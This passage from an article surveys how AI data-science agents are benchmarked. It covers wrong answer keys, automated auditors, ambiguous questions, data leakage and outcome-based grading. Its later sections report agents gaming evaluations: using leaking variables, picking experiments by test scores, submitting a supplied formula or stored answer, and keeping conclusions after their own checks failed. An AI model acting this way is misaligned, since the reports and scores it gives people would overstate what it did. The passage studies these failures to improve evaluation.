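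The earlier formula for the expected score, S = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g, makes the bias visible. An audit of failures can at best bring f, the rate of false fails, down to zero, which leaves

S = p + (1 − p)g

After a perfect audit of the failures alone, the score is higher than p, the true share of acceptable work, whenever the grader passes some bad work. In the earlier example with p = 0.5, errors of 10% in each direction cancelled and left the correct score of 0.50. The audit would raise it to 0.55, so the benchmark would contain fewer errors but its score for this agent would be less accurate.

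For ELT-Bench the bias is probably small, since a table with many columns seldom matches by luck. The engineers who tested the new script also checked 15 columns that both scripts had accepted, and accepted them all. But they judged whether the agent's values were equivalent to the stored ones, so they would not have noticed if the agent and the benchmark had made the same mistake, as SFT CodeS-15B and the BIRD annotators did.

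The same kind of shared assumption could have affected the diagnosis of failures. The auditing model looked for a query that would reproduce the stored column. If the benchmark's own query had wrongly counted duplicates, the model could have reproduced its result by counting them too, and a reviewer might then have blamed the agent for leaving them out. Only 30 of the 660 mismatches were classified as wrong reference answers, whereas Jin and colleagues had to change the stored query in 41 of their 100 BIRD questions. The benchmarks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but part of the gap may come from the audit's use of the stored answer as its target.

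An audit avoids both problems if it samples passes as well as failures and has people solve the task before they see the stored answer, but it takes much more work. Three engineers had separately attempted each of the 30 columns that the ELT-Bench auditors deleted, and the engineers still often disagreed.

### What automated auditors find and miss

Because expert time is expensive, several groups have built agents that search benchmarks for faults. Most of these agents compare the parts of a task. *AgentSuite* (2026), for example, introduces a pipeline that looks for mismatches between connected parts, such as the user's request and the tools. Such an auditor can examine a task before any agent has attempted it.

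*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference program, grading script and description of the software environment. The model works through them in a fixed order and lists any contradictions, citing the lines of code that show them. BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One task required the agent to write molecules in SMILES, a notation that spells out chemical structure in letters and symbols, but the grader searched the output for drug names, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. Specialists had already reviewed the task in several rounds.

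We cannot tell from those 12 faults how many others BenchGuard missed, because the auditing process itself found them. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, offers a fairer test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of them exactly and 3 in part, while the best single model identified 13. All five missed the remaining issue, an unclear definition of "frequency ratio".

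The full audit of the 50 tasks cost less than $15 and produced 383 findings, with many duplicates across models. Only 111 at least partly matched an issue that an expert had identified. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and judged 24, which concerned five tasks, to be strong signs of a real fault. In one task, the grader strips the minus sign from answers. In another, the reference program silently drops two samples that aren't mentioned in the question. All five models flagged the missing samples, which the experts had overlooked. Most of the remaining findings were complaints about grading with no demonstrated harm, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for details that the agent could have looked up.

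Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe a broader audit in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They ran their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks of many kinds. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. People checked 56 of the major issues and confirmed 73% as stated and 91% at least in part. Multiplying 25.7% by these rates suggests that roughly 19% to 23% of the tasks have a real major issue, not counting those the auditor missed. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed 21 issues. The auditor found 14 of these exactly and 3 in part, and missed the other 4.

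The table compares the auditors where researchers had something to check them against. "Precision" is the share of an auditor's findings that people confirmed or that matched a known fault. In each range, the lower figure counts only exact matches and the higher figure also includes partial ones.

| Auditor | Tested on | Known faults found exactly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR-Agent | BIRD Mini-Dev | 138 of 161 | 83% |
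| SAR-Agent | Spider 2.0-Snow | no earlier list | 89% |
| BenchGuard, one model | BIXBench, 50 tasks | 13 of 24 | 39–68% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | BIXBench, 50 tasks | 15 of 24 | 50–71% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 | 58–71% |

The lower precision figures are partly due to how precision was measured. Comparing a tool's findings with a list made by experts counts any finding not on the list as an error, including BenchGuard's finding about the two missing samples. For SAR-Agent, people judged each finding on its merits, which is the better method and explains some of its lead. In the preprint of the BIRD audit, the researchers put its cost at $0.44 per example for BIRD and $1.11 for Spider. At these prices, a benchmark's creators could easily run such a tool before publication and still have an expert read every finding. They should not delete tasks based on the tool's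 findings alone, since somewhere between a tenth and a half of them may be mistaken.

Removing the flagged tasks also does not show what agents would have scored with a fair grader. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 227 of DABstep's 450 questions, 120 of them for major issues. In a second audit, the tool could also read records of agents' runs. When Wang and colleagues dropped every DABstep question flagged in that audit, the models' scores rose by about 12.8 percentage points on average. Some of that rise must come from removing unfair questions. But questions with many conditions are easier to misword and harder to answer, so dropping them also makes the benchmark easier. ELT-Bench's auditors avoided most of this problem by correcting the grader and keeping the tasks.

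An auditor that can see the run may also be inclined to excuse a failed agent, but Wang and colleagues report a test that counts against this as the explanation for the extra issues such an auditor finds. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that audits which alter a benchmark and observe how the scores change are also fragile. An audit's conclusions need checking just as the scores it corrects do.

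### Whether to remove ambiguity

Auditors agree that a wrong answer key needs fixing, but they differ on how to handle unclear instructions. Jin and colleagues rewrote ambiguous BIRD questions, and the experts who revised BIXBench mostly added missing details, which accounted for 21 of the 24 issues they identified. Zanoli and colleagues kept the ambiguous columns because real requests are often vague and, in their view, a capable agent should be able to handle them.

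Dealing with vagueness is part of an analyst's work. Asked about the 2010 season, a good analyst would ask which season the client meant, choose one and say so, or supply both. In ELT-Bench, the agent works alone and cannot ask, and the grader accepts only the 2010/11 figures. An agent that noticed the ambiguity and documented a different choice would get the same zero as one that never noticed it, while another could pass by luck. Zanoli and colleagues recommend that a person should settle such questions in practical systems, a step the benchmark leaves out.

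Other unclear instructions do test a skill, because the agent can resolve them by looking at the data. A request may mention the USA where the data has "United States", and an agent that checks the column before filtering it will notice. BenchGuard tells its models to ignore details that an agent could discover in the files and to report choices that it could not, such as an unstated threshold. Auto Benchmark Audit similarly bases its severity scale on whether most of five experienced people in the field, given only the prompt, could reliably produce work that passes. A hard task with a clear goal has no fault on this scale, and neither does a vague prompt that everyone in the field would read the same way. The football column is therefore faulty by this standard, but the "USA" request is not.

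Adding detail to a prompt can also weaken the test, because each addition takes a decision away from the agent. A prompt that settles every decision tests little more than whether the agent can follow instructions. In one BIXBench question, which asks for the difference between two medians, the experts added that the answer should be a decimal and not a percentage, although the grader, a language model, already accepted both. For the growth-rate column, the ELT-Bench auditors instead changed the grader to accept either format. That left the task unchanged, but such a rule must be narrow, because a value 100 times too small is a real error in a column that explicitly calls for percentages.

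The choice of what to repair also affects which agent ranks highest. In the preprint of the BIRD audit, the researchers ranked the 16 agents on the fully corrected questions and on a version in which people had repaired only the stored queries, not the wording or background information. The two rankings correlated at 0.59, so the order of the agents depended considerably on whether someone had also corrected the questions. Clearer wording would not settle every case, because competent analysts can disagree about method even when they understand a question in the same way.

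## Questions with more than one defensible answer

Whether a question has one right answer depends on what is being asked. Suppose a company wants to use its records on eight employees to learn about a training course. The table gives their annual pay in thousands of dollars.

| Grade | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 30 | 32, 32, 32 |
| Senior | 50, 50, 50 | 52 |

"What is the average pay of the people who took the course?" is a computation with one correct answer, 45. "What do people who took the course typically earn?" is an underspecified request, because "typically" could mean the average (45) or the median (50). The person asking could resolve this by saying which they meant. "Did the course raise pay?" is an open inference, because the question is clear but the data allow more than one answer.

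One analyst compares the two columns and finds that people who took the course earn 8 more on average (45 against 37). Another compares people of the same grade and finds that those who took the course earn 2 less, among juniors and seniors alike. The first comparison makes sense if the course helped people win promotion, because their higher grade is then part of the course's effect. The second makes sense if the company mostly sent people who were already senior. The table doesn't show whether the course or the promotion came first. A benchmark that accepts only +8 or only −2 would fail one of the two analysts.

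Professionals disagree in much the same way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams analysed the same football records to test whether referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, so a benchmark that accepted only "yes" would have failed almost a third of them.

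### Opposed analysts with the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how much agents' answers differ on questions of this kind. They chose four questions on which published research disagrees: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each question came with a large real dataset.

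Every agent's instructions began with a persona, a short description of a scientist with a strong belief. On immigration, one persona worried about the cost to welfare systems and wanted tougher laws, while the other thought immigration was broadly beneficial and wanted looser laws. The coffee personas also took opposite sides. On the other two questions, one persona believed in the effect and the other doubted it. All the agents had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and no prompt asked for a particular result. Each agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 as its finding. Twenty agents per persona on each question produced 160 reports in total.

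On the immigration question, the agents estimated how much the probability of supporting government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents tended to report an increase and the anti-immigration agents a decrease, and their estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Among 42 human teams who analysed the same survey, the gap between researchers with opposed views was 2.8 points. Findings on the other three questions also tended to favour the assigned belief. Similar gaps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so the disagreement did not come only from different readings of the question.

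The agents' logs show that the gap arose after the first round. Opposed agents started with nearly the same results, then tried increasingly different models. For example, two agents found almost the same small negative link between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent counted it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and decided to compare each country with itself over time. Both are ordinary choices for an analyst, like the two ways of comparing pay.

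A second model reviewed every report for major methodological errors. It passed 137 of the 160, and the gaps above are based only on those. Three people with doctoral-level statistical training also judged each of 40 reports, without knowing that an agent had written it or which persona the agent had. In 31 of the 40, at least two of the three found no major error. But the experts often disagreed, and their agreement averaged only 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance. They also worked from a written summary of each analysis, so they could not have caught mistakes in the code.

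A pass in this review means that a competent researcher could defend the analysis, not that the estimate is true. Miao and colleagues also gave agents immigration data in which the immigration figures had been shuffled among countries and years, so the right answer was that immigration had no effect. The opposed personas still reached opposed conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. An open inference can therefore have a single true answer that accepted methods fail to identify.

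Agents would probably disagree less in an ordinary benchmark run than they did with personas, since the prompt told each agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets under five framings, one of them neutral, and fixed the quantity to be estimated. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but pressing the agents to find support for it made a large one. The share of "supported" verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent framing than under the most sceptical.

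But some of the disagreement arose even under the neutral framing. One question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. Even among runs that passed an automated audit, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, and the strength of the evidence varied widely under every framing.

### How stable one agent's answer is

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, propose two checks on an agent's answer to a yes-or-no question. The agent, which is GPT-5.2-Codex in their main experiment, answers on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). They run it 100 times on the real data with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant extra column, anonymous column names, or a hint that the answer is probably "yes" or "no". They run it another 100 times after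 shuffling each column separately, which destroys the relationships between columns.

An agent passes the Yes check if its average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check compares the distribution of its answers on the real data, f, with the distribution on the shuffled data, f₀:

OVL = ∫ min(f(x), f₀(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 if the two distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues count anything below 0.2 as a pass. They applied both checks to 11 datasets from an earlier benchmark, BLADE.

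| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 |
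| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 |
| Do group size and location affect who wins monkeys' contests? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 |
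| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 |
| Does children's tendency to follow the majority vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 |

The agent passed both checks on the first five questions. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported on the other six, although the agent answered "yes" in at least one run on every dataset. The agent mostly answered "no" on five of those six, which makes the finding milder.

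The question about schools was the only one on which the agent both leaned towards "yes" and failed the Overlap check. Its answers on the shuffled data averaged 17, so even there it did not often see patterns in noise. The overlap more likely arose because its answers on the real data varied so much, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a benchmark ran the agent only once on this question, whether the agent passed would depend largely on luck.

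Neither check shows which answer is true, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. The hurricane question, for example, comes from a 2014 paper that argued that hurricanes with female names are deadlier because people take them less seriously. Critics disputed the finding in the same journal within months. Whether the benchmark would mark the agent's usual "no" correct depends on whether it took its reference answer from the paper or from the critics.

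To compare the agent with people, Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists rate the 29 teams' reports on the football question using the same scale of 0 to 100. Of the human reports, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. With only 29 teams, that difference could be due to chance. The human scores were more spread out, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. People as well as agents disagree, at least on this question. The agent's greater consistency doesn't show that it is more accurate, because all its runs used the same model, while the human reports came from 29 separate teams.

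### Simulated data with a known mechanism

Benchmark authors can make sure a true answer exists by generating the data themselves. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) starts with a diagram of which variables affect which, adds equations, and generates a table of data from them. A language model then writes a story that fits the diagram. The agent receives the story and the table but not the equations, which give the grader the true effect. In the pay example, the story would reveal whether promotion came before or after the course, so only one of the two comparisons would be right.

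This method also allows questions that cannot be answered from the data, where the agent should decline to give a number. On the harder of the benchmark's two exams, GPT-6 Astra declined correctly on all 56 such tasks in each of three runs, while Gemma 4 26B did so less than half the time. A benchmark that stores a number for every question cannot test this skill.

Evaluators can also grade an agent's stated uncertainty when they know the true effects, which they would not with real data. Leban and colleagues collected 2,231 intervals from 12 agents, each meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true effect. Only 39% contained it. Many of the tasks had deliberately noisy measurements, but even with clean data the figure was 79%. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow.

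Simulating the data does not settle which assumptions an analyst may make. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. A hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The agent has to decide whether the data can reveal the average effect of irrigation on erosion across all farms.

The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it affects erosion only through irrigation. Comparing farms with high and low subsidies can therefore show the effect of irrigation on farms where the subsidy changed the farmer's decision. Extending that result to all farms requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere. Leban and colleagues allow no such assumption, so the correct answer is that the average effect across all farms cannot be determined.

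Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a simple additive relationship and answered that the effect could be determined. Kimi K2.6 worked out why the answer should be "no", but guessed that the question came from a course with a less strict answer key, so it answered "yes" and failed. Leban and colleagues make a fair point that the story never states the relationship Claude assumed. Still, researchers often make and defend such assumptions, and the grader gives no credit for doing so openly. The strict rule affects many grades. Agents wrongly treated an effect as determinable 796 times, and 502 of those involved an instrument.

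The greater limitation is that the story supplies the causal diagram, which every agent recovered almost perfectly. With real data, working out what affects what is often the hardest and most disputed part of the question.

### Judging the whole report

*DSAEval* (2026) keeps real data and relaxes the grading instead. Its 641 problems draw on 285 datasets, and the agent submits a notebook of code and a written report. Two judge models score the reasoning, the code and the result from 0 to 10, and the benchmark averages their scores:

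overall = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

The judges see a stored answer, but their prompt describes it as one possible solution and includes an instruction to credit other valid approaches. Both analysts in the pay example could score well, and one who explained why the two comparisons differ could score higher.

A judge can also allow for a mistake in the question. In one problem, the agent must train a forecasting model on the first 5,000 readings from a wind turbine and test it on "the next 15 observations (index 1000 to 1014)", but those indices fall within the training data. A judge could accept a test on the 15 readings that follow the first 5,000, whereas a script that compares the answer with a stored number would reject it.

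Three doctoral candidates scored one agent's answers to all 641 problems. The judge models' overall scores correlated with the candidates' scores at 0.87 and differed from them by 0.36 points on average. A third judge model was dropped because its scores were much further from the human ones. The two remaining judges differed from each other by about one point per task across all 13 agents.

Agreement on general quality is weaker evidence that a judge can tell a defensible method from an indefensible one. In a more direct test by Miao and colleagues, their reviewing model agreed with the majority of the experts on 28 of 40 analyses, but a reviewer that passed every analysis would have agreed on 31. The experts agreed so little with each other that there may be no firm standard for such a judge to match.

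DSAEval's rubric also mixes correctness with polish. A result that is correct and as good as the stored answer earns only 5 or 6 points out of 10. A 9 or 10 requires something much better, such as charts fit for publication. An average of 8 therefore does not mean that an agent got 80% of the problems right.

### Accepting several answers

A grader could instead store every defensible answer. This suits underspecified requests, such as the ambiguous football season in ELT-Bench, because they usually have only a few sensible readings. For the pay question, the grader could accept +8 and −2, but it should reject values in between, such as 3, because neither comparison produces them.

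Open inferences on real data can have far too many defensible answers for this to work. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models of the immigration question that had passed automated review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. To compare the models, they divided each estimate by its standard error to get a Z-statistic, which conventionally counts as significant beyond about ±2. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9.

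A grader that accepted this whole range would pass a report of a strong negative effect, a significant positive effect or no effect. It would almost never fail sound work, but an agent could pass by answering zero without opening the data. The range also depends on the agents, prompts and reviewer that produced the models, so another team might get a different range.

When a question has more than one defensible answer, a better approach is to ask the agent for them. Bertran and colleagues recommend that AI-generated analyses show how the result changes under other reasonable choices. For the pay question, a benchmark could require the agent to report both comparisons and identify the missing fact that would decide between them. An agent could not meet that requirement by guessing one number correctly, but the benchmark's designers would still have to decide which alternatives count.

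### The case for single answers

Benchmark designers can avoid most of these problems by asking only questions with one defensible answer, and they have good reasons to. Much of an analyst's daily work involves such questions, such as which fees apply to a payment or which customers placed an order last month. A script can grade them cheaply and consistently. An agent that fails them is also unlikely to be reliable on harder ones.

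Detailed enough instructions can narrow an open question to nearly one answer. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 teams in the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates still clustered around the team's estimate.

DSAEval also selected for clear questions, although it is designed for open-ended work. It rejected 1,780 of 2,421 candidate problems for faults that included vague or underspecified wording. One problem it kept asks for a sentiment analysis of social media posts and specifies how to clean the text, which scoring tool to use and which scores count as positive.

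When benchmark authors add detail to a prompt to make a question determinate, they make the choices on which analysts differ. Rewolinski and colleagues reran analyses of ten datasets with small changes and had a model compare the runs step by step. The agents were most consistent in choosing the main explanatory variables, because the question usually dictates them. They were less consistent in choosing what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and least consistent in drawing the final conclusion. A high score on determinate questions is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent can carry out a specified analysis than that it can choose a sound one.

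## When unsound methods earn good scores

An agent can give the right answer, or predict well on held-out data, by a method that would fail in real use. The clearest cases are in predictive modelling, because the result is a score on test rows and many faults can raise that score. The best documented fault is data leakage, where a model relies on information it would not have in practice.

### A payment model that works only in the test

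One task in *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) concerns a model that predicts failed payments. The data include a column, lastPaymentFailedAt, that gives the date of each customer's latest failed payment. The reference answer requires the agent to leave this column out, and the judge marked down a response that included it.

An invented example shows why the column is dangerous. A company with 1,000 customers exports its records on 1 April and wants a model that predicts who failed to pay in March. The column holds a March date for the 100 customers who failed, and is empty or holds an earlier date for everyone else. An agent trains a model on 800 rows and tests it on the other 200, which include 20 failures. The model learns that a March date means a failed payment, so it finds all 20 failures and raises no false alarms.

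The company then runs the model on 1 April to find the customers who will fail to pay in April. No customer has an April date yet, so the model flags nobody and misses every failure. If 100 customers fail again, its accuracy is still 90%, the same as predicting that everyone will pay. A sound model, using only payment history from before March, might have found 8 of the 20 failures in the test. It would have been far more useful than the leaky model, despite ranking below it on any leaderboard.

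### Faulty validation

Held-out scores mislead when the test rows are not truly separate from the training rows. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) discusses three common ways this happens. Overlap leakage puts identical or nearly identical cases in both sets, such as two visits by one patient. Preprocessing leakage occurs when the analyst computes something from all the rows, such as the average used to fill in missing values, before setting the test rows aside. In multi-test leakage, the analyst tries many models on the test rows and reports the best result.

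Multi-test leakage can raise a score even if no model is better than the others. Suppose an agent tests 20 models on the same 200 rows, and each model has a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average, but its expected accuracy on new data will still be 70%.

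People make these mistakes too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors across 30 scientific fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* identifies leakage as a pervasive cause of irreproducible results in machine-learning-based science. The *Grammar* paper argues that language models will repeat the errors because so much of the code they learned from contains them.

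The experimental evidence is more mixed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers on it. They invented a classification task, so that no model could have memorized it, and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% flipped, a model that had learned the true rule perfectly would score about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels in training.

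Neither system did so, but both used test results to choose which experiments to report, favouring those with strong test scores even when their validation results were weak. This is the same selection effect as in the example of the 20 models.

### When a hidden test set catches leakage

A hidden test set corrects for faults that affect only the agent's own estimate of its model's accuracy. An agent whose validation rows overlap with its training rows may report 95% accuracy, but the benchmark records the model's accuracy on the hidden rows, perhaps 80%. The benchmark score is then fair, but most benchmarks do not penalise the agent for its false claim, which a user with no hidden test set would probably have believed.

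A hidden test set cannot reveal a fault that its own rows share. In the payments example, the 200 test rows came from the same export as the training rows and had the same March dates, so keeping them secret would have made no difference. Test rows exported on 1 March would have revealed the fault, because the column could not yet contain a March date. Similarly, a model that has learned to recognise individual patients will lose its advantage only if the hidden rows come from new patients.

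Hiding the test rows also fails if the agent can submit many times and see each score, since it can then select the model that happens to suit those rows. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can also get the winning entries for the contest it is being tested on, through web searches or stored knowledge. Its model may then be sound and score well on new data, but the score is little evidence of how the agent would do on a new problem.

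### LeakBench and the prediction of hospital deaths

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that build clinical models avoid using information from after the time of prediction. The models estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. In the main experiment, they make this prediction at admission, so the agents must not use the patient's length of stay, later procedures or later complications. The agents could inspect the data with Python and then had to choose the variables, the type of model and the evaluation method.

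LeakBench checks five aspects of validity. The most serious is leakage, which it divides into two checks. Every variable must be available at prediction time, and no patient may appear in both the training and test data. The predicted risks must also be well calibrated, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. The agent must report results for each hospital as well as a pooled figure, because a model can work well on average but badly at one hospital.

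The fourth aspect, support, concerns patients with diagnosis codes that were absent from the training data. An agent may refer these cases to a person, but it fails if it issues poor predictions for them. Finally, acting on the model's predictions must have a greater net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, at every risk threshold from 2% to 10%. Net benefit weighs correctly predicted deaths against false alarms.

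The table shows the share of runs in which an agent used at least one leaking variable. The agent had to maximise the same standard accuracy measure in every condition.

| Model and month (2026) | Prediction time not stated | Told to predict at admission | Also warned of an audit | Given feedback from the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, August | 10/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
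| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | 10/10 | 0/10 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10/10 | 0/10 | not run | not run |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0/3 | 0/3 | not run | not run |

The two newer models in the full September runs always obeyed a stated time limit but never inferred an unstated one. Their failures in the first condition are therefore partly due to the instruction. Bao and colleagues attribute these failures to a misspecified objective and do not accuse the agents of cheating. They also tested a simple program, with no language model, that adds whichever variable most improves the score, and it chose the leaking variables too.

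Still, a careful analyst would question using a patient's total length of stay to predict death at admission. Claude found that the leaking variables raised the score, then excluded them because they would not be known in time. It was run three times per condition through a chat interface, so the results show that an agent can work out this limit for itself, but not how often Claude would. A benchmark that supplies only files and a metric resembles the first condition, unless its designers have already removed the leaking columns.

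### Why the usual accuracy measure hid the leak

The agents had to maximise the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leaking variables raised the AUROC by only about 0.06 on the simulated hospital data and by 0.07 on MIMIC-IV, a set of 430,731 real admissions. Four smaller models that ran locally all leaked and scored between 0.80 and 0.86, scores that most readers would not find suspicious.

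Another measure, the AUPRC, changed much more. It averages precision, the share of flagged patients who die, over different thresholds for flagging a patient. Leakage raised the AUPRC by 0.38 on MIMIC-IV. On the simulated data, one standard model scored 0.45 with the leaking variables and 0.27 after Bao and colleagues removed them and refitted the model.

The two measures differ so much because death is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model catches 100 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the survivors. It flags 490 survivors, so its precision is 100/590, or 17%. If leakage reduces the false alarms to 1% of survivors, precision rises to 100/198, or 51%. The AUROC changes less because it depends on the share of survivors flagged, which falls by only four percentage points.

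The simple program still selected every leaking variable in all ten runs when it maximised the AUPRC instead. Both measures had also gone up on test data that the agent never saw, because the test patients' records contained the later information too. The refit without the leaking variables exposed the fault, but such a refit requires someone to know when each variable became available.

### How far feedback repaired the models

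When LeakBench's checks listed the offending variables and the required changes, a DeepSeek agent went from passing half of the six checks to passing all of them in each of three runs. Its AUPRC without leakage was 0.269, close to the 0.261 of a model Bao and colleagues built by hand. Following such specific feedback involves little more than carrying out instructions.

When a smaller model was told only the general rule that it must not use later information, it removed all the leaking variables in all three runs. In two of them it also discarded some legitimate variables, and its average AUPRC was 0.226. Telling the same model only that it had failed, or asking it to try again, never worked. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that the model could apply the rule once it was told.

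A fixed program that dropped every flagged variable and refitted the model also removed the leak, so the repair did not require a language model. Both methods depend on a truthful record of where each variable came from. An agent that combined length of stay with other columns into a "risk score" would fail if it gave the true source or none, but it would pass if it falsely listed only admission data. Clinical experts have not yet validated LeakBench's rules.

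### Analyses that should have stopped

An agent can also err by continuing an analysis after its own checks show that the data cannot support it. For example, an engineer studying why a factory's parts vary in width should first test the gauge. If much of the measured variation comes from the gauge, using it to compare machines may be pointless.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks built around industrial quality-control rules that determine whether an analysis should continue. For example, the gauge must account for no more than 30% of the study's total variation and must distinguish at least five levels. At many points in the workflow, one version of the data meets the rule and another breaks it, so an agent cannot do well by always continuing or always stopping.

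An automatic scorer read the record of each agent's analyses. Across 13 models, it judged 92% of decisions correct when the agent should have continued, but only 19% when the agent should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly recorded a failed check, then ran the analysis that the check ruled out. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in 800 runs of research tasks. In 82.5% of those runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work but left its conclusion unchanged.

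The scorer in DMAIC-Bench counts any forbidden computation as an error, even if the agent doesn't rely on the result. Three quality-control experts therefore reviewed a sample of 60 decisions without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and judged what each report concluded.

| Correct action | Correct according to the scorer | Correct according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or change course (40 decisions, weighted) | 17% | 50% |
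| Continue (20 decisions) | 90% | 75% |

The automatic scorer was much harsher than the experts where the agent should have stopped, and more lenient where it should have continued. Of the 32 reports it marked wrong on the decision to stop, 17 used the invalid evidence. The other 15 left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. Where continuing was correct, 6 of the 20 reports claimed more than their evidence supported, even though the agent had done the right analyses.

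Two reports calculate Ppk, an index of how well a process stays within its specification limits, when it cannot support a conclusion about the process. The first warns that the process was unstable, but its summary still presents the index as the process's long-term performance. The second repeats the limitation wherever it gives the index and does not approve the process. A rule that forbids the calculation would fail both reports, even though only the first presents the index as a finding about the process.

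Peng and colleagues use the scorer to measure whether an agent restrains itself and the experts to measure whether its report is valid. The 19% therefore does not mean that agents reach invalid conclusions in the other 81% of cases. The experts' estimate was 47%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 61%. The rules are also stricter than normal practice. In a private collection of 155 quality projects, only 16 of 63 gauge studies applied the rule about distinguishing five levels.

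The ordinary instructions did not say that stopping early could count as finishing the task. When Peng and colleagues added this, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on all stop decisions rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models remained below 50% on stop decisions. Unclear instructions therefore explain part of the failure, but not all of it for most models.

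### Grading the outcome or the process

Outcome grading takes little effort and gives the same result each time. It also lets the agent use a method the benchmark's designers never considered. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* that a data task rarely has one canonical solution, so any list of required steps risks excluding good work. If a model predicts well under the conditions in which people will use it, an unfamiliar method is a poor reason to fail it.

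The case for grading the process is that an agent can get a good outcome without using the skill under test. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to learn from examples how to solve a kind of equation. The accompanying notes gave the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent checked that this was consistent with the task and submitted it. Its error was almost zero, although it had not read the training data or fitted a model.

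Whether the route is acceptable depends on the purpose of the task. The formula is better than any fitted model, so it would please someone who only needed the solution, but it doesn't show whether the agent can learn from data. A fair process grader would therefore need the instructions to state the purpose.

Another agent had to search for a good error-correction design for a quantum computer. Its program contained a working search but by default skipped it and returned a stored answer. The final output would not reveal this. Fei and colleagues found successes achieved for the wrong reasons in 43.8% of runs, and circular validation or similar shortcuts in 69.0%. A judging agent that could open the files produced these figures, and its agreement with experts on 50 runs was good but imperfect (a kappa of 0.75).

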